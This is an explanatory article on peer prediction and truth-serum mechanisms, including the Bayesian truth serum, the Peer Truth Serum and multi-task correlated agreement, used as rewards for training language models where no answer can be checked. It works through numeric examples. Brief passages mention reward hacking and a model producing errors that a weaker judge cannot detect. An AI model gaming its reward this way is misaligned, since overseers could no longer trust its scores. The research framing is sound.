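# Peer prediction and truth serums as rewards for reasoning that cannot be checked

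## What is there to reward when no final answer can be checked?

Peer prediction is a family of mechanisms that score a report by comparing it with other reports rather than with the truth. Economists and computer scientists devised them for surveys and crowdsourcing, where an organiser wants honest answers but cannot verify them. Since 2025, researchers have used such scores to evaluate and train large language models. They do so because the standard method of training models to reason requires a final answer that someone can check, and much reasoning never produces one.

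In reinforcement learning, the standard method, a model writes a response to a prompt, a procedure assigns the response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics the procedure compares the answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can score many responses this way without a person inspecting each one. The paper contrasts such tasks with creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by software agents, which may have several valid outcomes whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences.

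### From a score to an update

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and is typically 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. A process reward, or step-level reward, is given for a single step in the chain of reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Process rewards usually come from a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a process reward model that gives its scores at step boundaries, such as line breaks, and rates each step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

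Rewards change a model only by way of an optimisation algorithm. A widely used one for reasoning is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each, and converts every score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If only one of four responses in a group is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or a fragment of one) in the right response and lowers it in the others. A clipping rule limits the gain from shifting a token's probability in a single update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and about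 144,000 questions, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

The formula uses only the differences between scores within a group, so any score that ranks responses to the same prompt sensibly will work, even if it doesn't come from an answer key. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that if all responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation erases the scale of the scores, so a group whose scores differ only by noise produces updates about as large as a group with one clearly better response. Softer scores nearly always contain this kind of noise, while exact checks rarely do.

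With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses. But responses are often long. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A single bit of feedback then applies to all of those tokens, including the false starts. Process rewards give feedback on individual steps. In the process version of GRPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step rewards from that point onward, so a mistake halfway through does not lower the advantage of the sound steps after it.

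### Where step labels come from

Process rewards, which give a model credit for good steps, don't fully avoid the need to check final answers. A process reward model has to learn from labelled steps, and most of the labels have come from checked final answers.

The best-known example is *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). People were then the main source of step labels, and annotators who could judge multi-step mathematics were expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* replaced them with sampling. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, it cuts the solution off just after that step, has a second model (the "completer") finish the problem several times from there, and compares each result with the answer key. The soft label is the share of completions that match the key. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion matches and 0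 otherwise. If three of eight completions match, the step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1.

To test the labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell when they sampled more, as expected from the definition, because with enough attempts some completion will reach the right answer even from a bad step. Training with step-level rewards still raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. A reward model that scored only whole solutions, and so needed no step labels, reached 81.8% and 31.3%, or about three fifths of each gain.

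Later work has reduced the computation this method needs and the noise in its labels, but it still relies on a final answer that can be checked. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search to locate the first wrong step, which requires fewer completions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses the finding that labels depend heavily on which model writes the completions. Some steps are overrated when that model reflects on its work, presumably because it corrects the error and still reaches the right answer. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) drops the completions and measures how each step shifts a model's probability of the correct answer relative to incorrect ones. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*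 (2026), a reward model judges every step but is rewarded in training only for predicting whether the whole solution is right.

All of these methods need the correct answer, and without it the soft label cannot be computed. Some other sources of step labels don't need it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists human annotation and formal verification tools, which check steps mechanically when someone can state them in a formal language. But human annotation is expensive, and few arguments about policy or literature can be stated in a formal language. A few recent papers, such as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), try to do without labels altogether.

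### What could make a step correct

A reasoning step can be "correct" in several senses, even when an answer key exists. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the criteria in use into four categories. A step is grounded if it agrees with the facts in the question or in the supplied evidence. It is valid if it contains no error, for instance if it follows from earlier steps. It is coherent if earlier steps have already supplied what it relies on, and it has utility if it helps reach the right final answer.

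*Math-Shepherd* measures utility, which is a reasonable stand-in for validity on easy problems but a poor one on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. This is one reason *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks for evidence about the intermediate steps before crediting a model with reasoning ability. Of the four criteria, only utility refers to the final answer, and how a missing answer affects it depends on why the answer is missing.

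Sometimes an answer exists but is slow or expensive to check. For example, a laboratory might need six months to find out whether a proposed experiment works. In these cases all four criteria keep their ordinary meaning, and a correct step is a valid one that leads towards the conclusion the check would confirm. The developer can also run the check on a small sample of cases and compare the results with a reward that is easier to compute, which makes it possible to discover that the easier reward is bad.

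In other cases nobody will ever know the answer, for example because a government collected no data on a policy it adopted, or because a forecast was conditional on an event that never happened. A true answer may well exist, but no amount of money would reveal it. The claim that a reasoning step makes a true conclusion more likely is still meaningful, but nobody can test it. A step can therefore be judged correct only in the narrower sense that it is faithful to the evidence, follows from the earlier steps, and expresses no more confidence than the evidence supports. A developer can test a reward on similar questions whose answers did become known, but has to assume that it will perform similarly on those that can't be resolved.

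Some tasks, such as writing an essay or giving career advice, have no single right answer against which to measure a step's utility in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense. A step can still misstate a fact or contradict the previous paragraph, and anyone would call those errors. Otherwise, how good a step is depends on the purpose and the reader, and competent readers will differ. Even coherence can be partly a matter of judgement. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a seemingly trivial statement ("A part of something is present in that something") that one dataset marks as necessary and another as unnecessary.

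Developers who face any of these situations usually turn to a language model as judge, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria. This extends rewards to many more tasks, but it replaces the answer key with a fallible evaluator. Yang and colleagues warn that bias and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) matter more as evaluation relies more on such proxies. The problem is worse when the judge is weaker than the model it scores, because the model may be able to produce errors that the judge cannot detect.

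### An assessment nobody will ever verify

Suppose a regional government must decide whether to pay small firms a subsidy for each apprentice they hire. The scheme would start everywhere on the same day, in the same month as a reform of vocational schools, and the government has no plan to collect data, so nobody will ever find out how many apprenticeships the subsidy created. Five language models with different training data, and therefore different background knowledge, read the same dossier. Each writes a chain of reasoning that ends in a verdict that the subsidy will work or that it will fail. One chain contains the step "most firms that claim the money would have hired an apprentice anyway". The whole verdict may depend on that step, and there will never be an answer key to check it against.

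This example mainly involves an answer that nobody will know, but it also has elements of the other cases. An official could check some steps against the dossier immediately, and the question of whether an extra apprenticeship is worth its cost to the taxpayer has no single right answer.

Peer prediction treats the five models as players in a game. A player's signal is what it privately believes or observes, and its report is what it says. If a model reads the evidence as pointing to failure, its signal is "fail". If it then writes "work" because earlier training favoured optimism, its report differs from its signal. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes this as a private answer that the participant either reports unchanged or transforms before reporting.

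Under a common prior, all players hold the same beliefs about how signals are distributed before they see their own. Suppose that, for any two of the five assessors, the prior assigns probability 0.4 to both having the signal "work", 0.4 to both having "fail", and 0.1 to each of the two ways they can differ. An assessor with the signal "work" should then expect a given peer to share it with probability 0.8. Qiu and colleagues call the common prior an unrealistic assumption and the biggest barrier to practical use, because people and models learn from different experience.

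In an equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payment by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. When players have private signals, each takes that expectation over what the others may have seen, and the equilibrium is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In a truthful equilibrium, everyone reports honestly, and nobody would gain by being the only one to report dishonestly. Equilibria can also be uninformative, meaning that reports do not depend on signals. For example, if the government paid assessors only for matching one another, always writing *work* would be an uninformative equilibrium, because an assessor who wrote anything else would no longer match the others.

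A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score for stating their true probability. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 and states 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 in natural logarithms. Overstating the belief as 0.95 lowers the expected score to −0.64, and hedging at 0.6 lowers it to −0.59. In general, for a true belief p and a stated probability q, the expected score p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) with respect to q, which is zero only when q equals p.

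Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the change in the log-probability of one particular text after another particular text has been read:

PMI(x; y) = log P(y given x) − log P(y)

Under the prior above, the probability that a peer's signal is "work" is 0.5 before the first assessor's signal is known, and 0.8 once that signal is known to be "work". The PMI of this pair is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the peer's signal is "fail" instead, the PMI is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. Mutual information is the average PMI over all possible pairs, weighted by their probability, and it measures how much knowing one signal improves the prediction of the other. Here it is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. It would be zero if the two signals were independent.

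The logarithmic rule cannot score a forecast of the subsidy's effect, because it needs an outcome and none will ever be observed. A peer's report, however, can be observed. In the scheme of Qiu and colleagues, a separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the second assessor's report before and after seeing the first assessor's report. The first assessor earns the resulting change in log-probability, which is the expert's estimate of the PMI of the two reports. Other mechanisms require more than a report, such as the Bayesian truth serum, in which each participant also predicts the others' answers.

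The argument for paying assessors this way is that honest and informative reports reflect the world, and so help predict what others who have examined it will report. If one assessor explains carefully why most of the firms would have hired anyway, the expert can better predict what the other four will write about those firms. But the explanation would also improve the expert's predictions if all five assessors had taken the idea from the same mistaken newspaper column.

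## How can a scoring rule pay for honesty without seeing the truth?

The simplest way to pay assessors whose verdicts nobody can verify is to reward agreement. The organiser pairs each assessor with a randomly chosen peer and pays a fixed sum if their reports match. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) calls this output agreement. It would work for the five assessors of the apprenticeship subsidy because their prior was symmetric, so an honest report would win the money four times out of five, whichever signal the assessor held. For many questions the prior is not symmetric, and paying for matches then gives people with unusual information a reason to hide it.

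### Why someone with a minority view would lie

Suppose the government instead asks each firm that claimed the subsidy whether it would have hired the apprentice without the money. Only the firm knows the answer. The firms have a common prior over two possible states, each with probability 0.5. In one state, 80% of firms hold the signal "yes" (they would have hired anyway), and in the other, 50% do.

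A firm with the signal "no" has learned something about the state, because "no" is more common in the 50% state. By Bayes' rule:

P(80% state, given "no") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 = 2/7

expected share of "yes" = 2/7 × 0.8 + 5/7 × 0.5 = 0.586

Before looking at its own case, the firm expected 65% of firms to hold "yes". Its own "no" lowers that figure to 58.6%, which is still more than half. If a match pays €1 and all other firms are honest, the firm expects 59 cents for writing "yes" and 41 cents for writing "no", so it should lie. A "yes" firm expects 68.5% of the others to agree with it and has no reason to lie. If all the "no" firms reason this way, every firm reports "yes" in both states, which is an uninformative equilibrium.

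*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who had a bad experience with a seller who has an excellent reputation still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so paying for agreement would discourage the complaint. Paying for matching reports is safe only if all participants think a peer is most likely to have the same signal they have. Faltings and colleagues call such beliefs self-dominating. People counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment probably meet this condition, but a customer disappointed by a well-reviewed product may not.

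Radanovic and Faltings (2013) prove in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* that no formula using only the answers can fix this for every possible prior. Faltings and colleagues give the intuition. Two people with different priors, one of whom observed x and the other y, may end up with the same beliefs about what their peers will report. A formula that depends only on the reports then offers both of them the same expected payment for each possible report, so it leads both to give the same report, and one of them is lying. The organiser therefore also needs either some knowledge of the prior or a second report from each participant.

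### Scoring the forecast that a report implies

Miller and colleagues assume that the organiser knows the prior. The organiser can then treat each answer as a forecast of a peer's answer, and score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the survey of firms, this takes three steps:

1. Firm A reports "no".
2. The organiser works out what a firm with that signal should expect, and records a forecast for A: firm B will say "yes" with probability 0.586 and "no" with probability 0.414.
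3. When B's report arrives, the organiser scores this forecast with the logarithmic rule and pays A the result.

A false "yes" from A would make the organiser record the forecast of a "yes" firm, 0.685 and 0.315. But A actually believes 0.586 and 0.414, so the false report has the lower expected score:

honest "no": 0.586 × log 0.586 + 0.414 × log 0.414 = −0.678

false "yes": 0.586 × log 0.685 + 0.414 × log 0.315 = −0.700

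Firm A has to trust the organiser's calculation and believe that B will be honest, but it doesn't have to do this arithmetic itself. Miller and colleagues prove that the truthful equilibrium is strict, meaning that a participant who lies while the others are honest expects to earn less than by telling the truth. The proof requires different signals to imply different forecasts of a peer's report, a condition that fails only by coincidence. It also assumes that participants care only about their average payment and not about risk.

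The scores are negative, and those for the two reports differ by only 0.022. The organiser can add a constant to every score, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing the equilibrium. But a small difference makes it expensive to outweigh a reason to lie. A firm that would have hired anyway might prefer to write "no" so that the government keeps the scheme. If that lie is worth €100 to the firm, the organiser would have to pay about €4,800 per unit of score, because honesty earns a "yes" firm only 0.021 more than lying. The firm's payment could then vary by about €3,700 depending on one other firm's answer. Averaging over many peers removes some of this variation. For participants who dislike risk, Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, with the score setting the chance of winning a fixed prize.

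Knowing the prior is a harder requirement. A site with a long history of ratings can estimate it. Miller and colleagues sketch a site that sorts products into nine types by how often buyers rate them highly and updates the probabilities of the types with each new rating. In their illustration, one good rating raises the chance that the next will be good from 0.50 to 0.59. A question that comes up only once, like the effect of this subsidy, has no such history.

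Private knowledge can also lead a reviewer to misreport. On a grant panel, she may know that most of the other reviewers are economists when the organiser does not. Her forecast then differs from the one the organiser would compute from her honest report, and she may distort the report to bring the two closer together. Miller and colleagues suggest letting reviewers report such private beliefs too, ideally before they see the proposal.

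### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, who published the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) in 2004, found a way to do without the organiser's knowledge of the prior. Each respondent reports an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, who use BTS as a training reward, give the score in this form for a respondent who answers k and predicts a share yⱼ for each answer j:

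score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the actual share of respondents who answered j, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The weight α is any positive number.

The first term is the information score, which is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term is the prediction score multiplied by a weight. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. In a large group, it works as a proper scoring rule, so respondents do best by predicting what they honestly expect, whatever answer they give.

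In the survey, honest "yes" firms predict 68.5% "yes" and 31.5% "no", and honest "no" firms predict 58.6% and 41.4%. The geometric mean weights these predictions by how many firms of each kind there are. In the 80% state, for example, the mean prediction for "yes" is 0.685 to the power 0.8 times 0.586 to the power 0.2, or 0.664. The other entries follow in the same way, with natural logarithms and unrounded intermediate values:

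| | 80% state | 50% state |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share, "yes" / "no" | 0.800 / 0.200 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| Mean prediction, "yes" / "no" | 0.664 / 0.333 | 0.633 / 0.361 |
| Information score for "yes" | +0.187 | −0.236 |
| Information score for "no" | −0.510 | +0.324 |

A "no" firm gives the 80% state a probability of 2/7 and the 50% state 5/7. Its expected information scores are therefore:

honest "no": 2/7 × (−0.510) + 5/7 × 0.324 = +0.086

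false "yes": 2/7 × 0.187 + 5/7 × (−0.236) = −0.115

A "no" firm, which would have lied if paid for matching, now does better by telling the truth, even though it still expects most firms to say "yes". A "yes" firm gives the two states probabilities of 8/13 and 5/13. It expects +0.024 for "yes" and −0.189 for "no", so it also does better by telling the truth.

The reason is that people's own signals affect what they expect of others. A "no" firm expects 41.4% of firms to say "no" and knows that "yes" firms expect only 31.5% to, so it believes the group underestimates "no". By the same logic, a "yes" firm believes the group underestimates "yes". Each firm therefore expects its own honest answer to be the surprisingly common one.

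That intuition is not yet a proof, because the respondent also has to average over the possible states. Suppose that the group is very large and that everyone else is honest. The actual share of answer k is then the true share in state w, and Bayes' rule turns the information score for k into

log P(w given k) − Σⱼ wⱼ log P(j given k) + terms that do not depend on k

where wⱼ is the share of people with signal j in state w. The first part is the log score of someone who forecasts the state from signal k. The second part subtracts the log score of someone who forecasts a random peer's signal from k. A respondent who holds signal i but reports k loses on the first part, because k implies the wrong forecast of the state. The lie also makes the forecast of the peer worse, and since the formula subtracts that forecast's score, the respondent gets some of the loss back.

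A firm that lies can never recover more than it loses. A peer's signal is only a noisy indication of the state, so two signals cannot differ more in what they imply about a peer than about the state. A "no" firm that lies loses 0.223 on the state and recovers 0.022 on the peer. Its net loss of 0.201 is the gap between +0.086 and −0.115. Under the method of Miller and colleagues with the logarithmic rule, the 0.022 is the entire advantage of honesty. In this example, BTS therefore gives a "no" firm about nine times as strong an incentive to be honest per unit of score.

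The prediction score lowers an honest "no" firm's total by 0.040 on average and an honest "yes" firm's by 0.049. With α equal to 1, their total expected scores are +0.046 and −0.025. These average to zero when weighted by the 35% chance of a "no" signal and the 65% chance of a "yes" signal. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the scores of any group sum to zero when α is 1. Honest firms with the more common signal, "yes", therefore expect to lose money, and the organiser may have to add a fixed fee to persuade them to take part.

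### Making the truth serum work in small groups

The calculation above assumed a very large group. Witkowski and Parkes show in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014) that BTS can reward lying in a small group. In their example, three people share a prior that gives a 0.7 probability that 80% of people hold the signal "high" and a 0.3 probability that only 10% do. Someone with the signal "high" expects a total score of −0.450 for answering honestly and +0.298 for answering "low".

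The failure comes from how the small-group formula estimates shares. Each term compares the respondent with the one remaining person, and smoothing keeps the estimated share away from 0 and 1. If that person says "high", the estimated share of "high" is 2/3. Honest people with the signal "high" predict 76%, so "high" appears less common than predicted even when all three say it. With the same prior and a very large group, honesty again earns a higher information score than lying, about +0.13 against −0.33. Witkowski and Parkes give +0.19 and −0.24 because they insert the expected share instead of averaging the score over the two states. The group size at which BTS starts to work depends on the prior, which the organiser does not know. A respondent who predicts 0% or 100% can also receive a score of minus infinity.

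Robust BTS solves these problems for questions with two possible answers and groups of three or more. Participants still report an answer and a prediction, and the organiser doesn't need to know the prior. To score firm A, the organiser takes firm B's prediction of the share of "yes" answers and moves it up if A answered "yes" or down if A answered "no". The prediction moves by its distance to 0 or 1, whichever is smaller. The organiser then scores this adjusted forecast against the answer of a third firm, C, and adds a score for A's own prediction of C's answer. Both scores use the quadratic rule, which gives 2y − y² if C answers "yes" and 1 − y² if C answers "no", where y is the forecast probability of "yes".

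The quadratic rule matters here because the expected loss from a forecast y when the true belief is p equals (p − y)², so a participant choosing between two forecasts prefers the one closer to p. The logarithmic rule does not have this property. Suppose that A holds "no" and that B, who holds "yes", predicts 68.5%. If A also knew B's signal, it would put the chance that C says "yes" at 61.7%. After the adjustment, A chooses between 100% and 36.9%, and 36.9% is closer. If B holds "no", A's informed belief would be 54.1% and the choice is between 100% and 17.1%, so the lower forecast is again closer. Averaged over both cases, A expects 0.67 for an honest "no" and 0.59 for a false "yes".

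The general proof uses the same comparison. B's prediction lies strictly between the beliefs A would hold under each of its two possible signals if A also knew B's signal. Adjusting the prediction toward A's true signal therefore brings it closer to A's belief than adjusting it the other way. Witkowski and Parkes conclude that honest answers and predictions form a strict equilibrium under any common prior that meets mild conditions. The two scores add up to between 0 and 2, so nobody can owe money.

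Radanovic and Faltings extended the approach to questions with more than two answers. Their version pays A only if A's answer x matches B's, and the payment is 1 divided by the share that B predicted for x. The organiser scores A's prediction separately with a proper scoring rule. A "no" firm expects 0.414/0.414, or 1, for answering "no". It expects only 0.586/0.685, or 0.86, for answering "yes", because the "yes" firms it would match predict a high share of "yes", which lowers the payment.

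This version works with as few as two participants, but it needs a further assumption about beliefs. For each answer x, participants who hold x must think a peer more likely to hold x than they would if they held any other answer. Radanovic and Faltings call this condition self-predicting, and it is weaker than the one needed when the organiser pays for matching answers. One of their examples has three possible signals, 0, 1 and 2. A participant who observes 0 thinks a peer most likely to have observed 1, with probability 0.4, and would therefore lie if the organiser paid for matching. The multi-valued version gives the same participant an expected score of 1.00 for reporting 0, against 0.67 for 1 and 0.60 for 2.

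Schemes that score the answer and the prediction separately need some assumption of this kind. Radanovic and Faltings prove that with three or more possible answers, no such scheme is truthful under every common prior. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) describes a later mechanism that handles small groups and many answers without restricting how people update their beliefs.

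### Paying more for rarer matches

The Peer Truth Serum goes back to asking only for an answer. The organiser publishes the distribution of all reports so far and pays for a match, but divides the payment by the published share of the answer:

payment for answer k = C / R(k) if a peer also reports k, and 0 otherwise

R(k) is the published share of answer k, and C is a positive constant. Someone who knows only the published distribution expects to earn R(k) × C/R(k) = C whichever answer they give. The organiser can subtract C from every payment so that uninformed participants earn nothing on average.

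Suppose that the published shares equal the prior, 65% "yes" and 35% "no", and that C is 1. A firm that observed "no" expects a payment of 0.414/0.35, or 1.18, for reporting "no" and 0.586/0.65, or 0.90, for reporting "yes". Reporting "no" pays more because the observation raised the firm's estimate of "no" above the prior and lowered its estimate of "yes". Faltings and colleagues require an observation to raise every participant's estimate of the observed answer by a larger factor than their estimate of any other answer. Participants who observed the same thing may otherwise update differently, which the method of Miller and colleagues does not allow.

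Honesty depends on how close the published shares are to the common prior. If the organiser starts with 50% for each answer, a match on either answer pays the same, as in simple payment for matching, and the "no" firm lies. In this example, both kinds of firm are honest as long as the published share of "yes" is between their own forecasts, 58.6% and 68.5%. The general theorem in *Peer Truth Serum* guarantees a truthful equilibrium when the published shares are close enough to the prior, and something weaker otherwise. How close they must be depends on how strongly observations change beliefs.

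The weaker guarantee allows what Faltings and colleagues call helpful lies. If the published share of "yes" is 50% and firms expect 65%, false reports of "yes" raise the published figure towards what the firms believe. The published distribution then converges to the true one even though some reports are false, provided that the firms' beliefs are closer to the truth than the published figures are. If the true share were instead 50% and the published share 55%, firms with a prior of 65% would still lie in favour of "yes" and push the figure away from the truth. The incentive also fades as the published shares become reliable, because firms that are certain of the true share learn nothing about their peers from their own signal and expect the same payment for either answer.

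Faltings and colleagues tested the Peer Truth Serum on Swissnoise, a public forecasting platform with questions such as whether Scotland would become independent. They randomly assigned users to the serum or to a prediction market, which pays according to the real outcome, and report about the same accuracy for both. They could compare accuracy because the outcomes became known. They expect similar quality on questions whose answers will never be known, but this is an assumption.

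The mechanisms differ mainly in what they ask of the participants and what they ask of the organiser:

| Mechanism | Each participant reports | Organiser must know | Group size | Honesty is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for matching | An answer | Nothing about the prior | 2 or more | Participants think their own signal the likeliest for a peer |
| Miller–Resnick–Zeckhauser | An answer | The full common prior | 2 or more; 3 to balance the budget | Different signals imply different forecasts |
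| BTS | An answer and a prediction | Nothing about the prior | Large; the threshold depends on the prior | Participants share a prior |
| Robust BTS, two answers | An answer and a prediction | Nothing about the prior | 3 or more | Participants share a prior |
| Robust BTS, many answers | An answer and a prediction | Nothing about the prior | 2 or more | Participants share a prior and have self-predicting beliefs |
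| Peer Truth Serum | An answer | A distribution close to the common prior | 2 or more per round | Participants share a prior, and each observation raises its own estimate by the largest factor |

None of the conditions in the last column rules out other equilibria, including ones in which a group coordinates on lying.

### Surprisingly common answers and true answers

Under BTS, an honest answer can still score badly. In the 80% state, a firm that honestly answers "no" receives an information score of −0.510. The incentive works on average across the states the firm considers possible when it answers, so a low score on a single question is weak evidence of dishonesty.

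A high score also does not make an answer true, because the mechanisms elicit signals, and signals can be wrong. When Mytsyk and colleagues apply BTS to a language model, the answer distribution in their theory represents what the model believes, which they note may differ from the correct answer. The organiser also cannot tell from the answers alone whether everyone has reversed them. If all the firms swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, their BTS scores would stay the same. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, study forecasts of yes-or-no events and find that the organiser needs outside information to tell honest forecasts from reversed ones. In their setting, it is enough to know whether the event happens more or less than half the time.

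Liu and colleagues also assume that participants' signals are independent once the truth is fixed. They exclude "side information" that participants could use to coordinate, because no mechanism could then guarantee honest forecasts without access to the truth. A newspaper column that all five assessors of the subsidy had read would be side information.

Under stronger assumptions, people's predictions of each other's answers can help identify the correct one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. The usual example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to get it wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers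 Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives a case where 60% vote "yes" but the average prediction for "yes" is higher, so the rule selects "no". Under the assumptions of Prelec and colleagues, the rule is certain to find the correct answer in the limit of an infinitely large crowd, even if the majority is wrong.

In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence, according to MIT. The rule returns a single answer without a probability. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) found that a model that outputs graded probabilities had a lower squared error than the rule in every study the paper examined.

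The surprisingly popular rule combines answers but pays nobody, so it gives respondents no reason to be honest. It relies on them voting and predicting sincerely, and on the better-informed ones knowing what the others will get wrong. Language models may not predict one another's mistakes in this way. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) finds that the rule does worse than a simple majority vote at combining their answers.

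## What is guaranteed when reports are scored by the information they share?

A mechanism that works on a single question has to get the usual frequency of each answer from the organiser's knowledge of the prior, the participants' predictions or a published record. If the same people answer many similar questions, the organiser can observe that frequency directly, and can also start to tell whether people agree because they examined the same thing or because they always write the same word.

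Single-question mechanisms often handle this second problem badly. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that participants in Robust BTS earn the maximum possible reward if they all give the same answer every time, while honest participants may earn less.

### Subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway

Suppose the government has several hundred applications for the apprenticeship subsidy and asks assessors whether each firm would have hired anyway. On any application, two assessors both hold the signal "yes" with probability 0.40 and both hold "no" with probability 0.30. They differ with probability 0.15 in each direction, so each holds "yes" on 55% of applications.

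Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a payment for questions with two answers. In its simplest version, the organiser does the following:

1. Take a file that both assessors read, and pay 1 if their reports on it match.
2. Take one other file from assessor A and a different one from assessor B, and subtract 1 if those two reports match.
3. Keep the choice of files secret until the reports are in.

The expected payments for a few strategies are:

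| Strategy | Match on the same file | Match on different files | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.700 | 0.505 | +0.195 |
| Both always write "yes" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| A always writes "yes", B is honest | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.700 | 0.505 | +0.195 |
| A reverses every answer, B is honest | 0.300 | 0.495 | −0.195 |

Scoring matches alone would give 1.00 to assessors who always write "yes" and 0.70 to honest ones. The subtraction removes the whole advantage of writing "yes" without reading.

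It also rewards honest minority reports. An assessor who holds "no" thinks a peer will write "yes" with probability 0.33 on this file and 0.55 on other files. Because "yes" is less likely than usual here, "no" is the better report. It would still be better if "yes" were the signal on 90% of files and the assessor's own "no" lowered the probability of a peer's "yes" only to 70%. In that case, an assessor paid for matching a peer would falsely report "yes".

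Dasgupta and Ghosh also considered effort, since an assessor can guess without reading the file. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and two honest assessors are each right 60% of the time, they each earn 0.02 per file on average. At 90% accuracy they each earn 0.32, and guessing earns nothing. If assessors who make an effort are right more than half the time and the files look alike before anyone reads them, careful, honest work is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward.

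Guessing by everybody is still an equilibrium, but any chance, however small, that an assessor's peer is a trusted person who always reports honestly can break it. Guessing still earns zero, while honest work now has a positive expected reward, so large enough payments make it worth the effort. The organiser doesn't need to know who the trusted people are. If assessors were simply paid for matching, the organiser would have to identify the trusted people and pay extra for agreeing with them, and the extra payment would grow as they became rarer.

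### Correlated agreement for more than two answers

The same payment can fail when some answers are close to one another. Suppose the assessors rate the evidence in each file as weak, mixed or strong, with the joint probabilities below. The brackets show the difference between each probability and its value if the two assessors' signals were independent. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) call the table of these differences the Delta matrix in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*.

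| | B: weak | B: mixed | B: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak | 0.16 (+0.07) | 0.10 (+0.01) | 0.04 (−0.08) |
| A: mixed | 0.10 (+0.01) | 0.16 (+0.07) | 0.04 (−0.08) |
| A: strong | 0.04 (−0.08) | 0.04 (−0.08) | 0.32 (+0.16) |

The expected payment is the sum of the differences for all pairs of signals that lead to matching reports. Honest assessors earn 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.16 = 0.30. If both write "weak" whenever their signal is "weak" or "mixed", they also collect the two differences of 0.01 and earn 0.32, even though their reports no longer separate two signals that the government wanted to tell apart.

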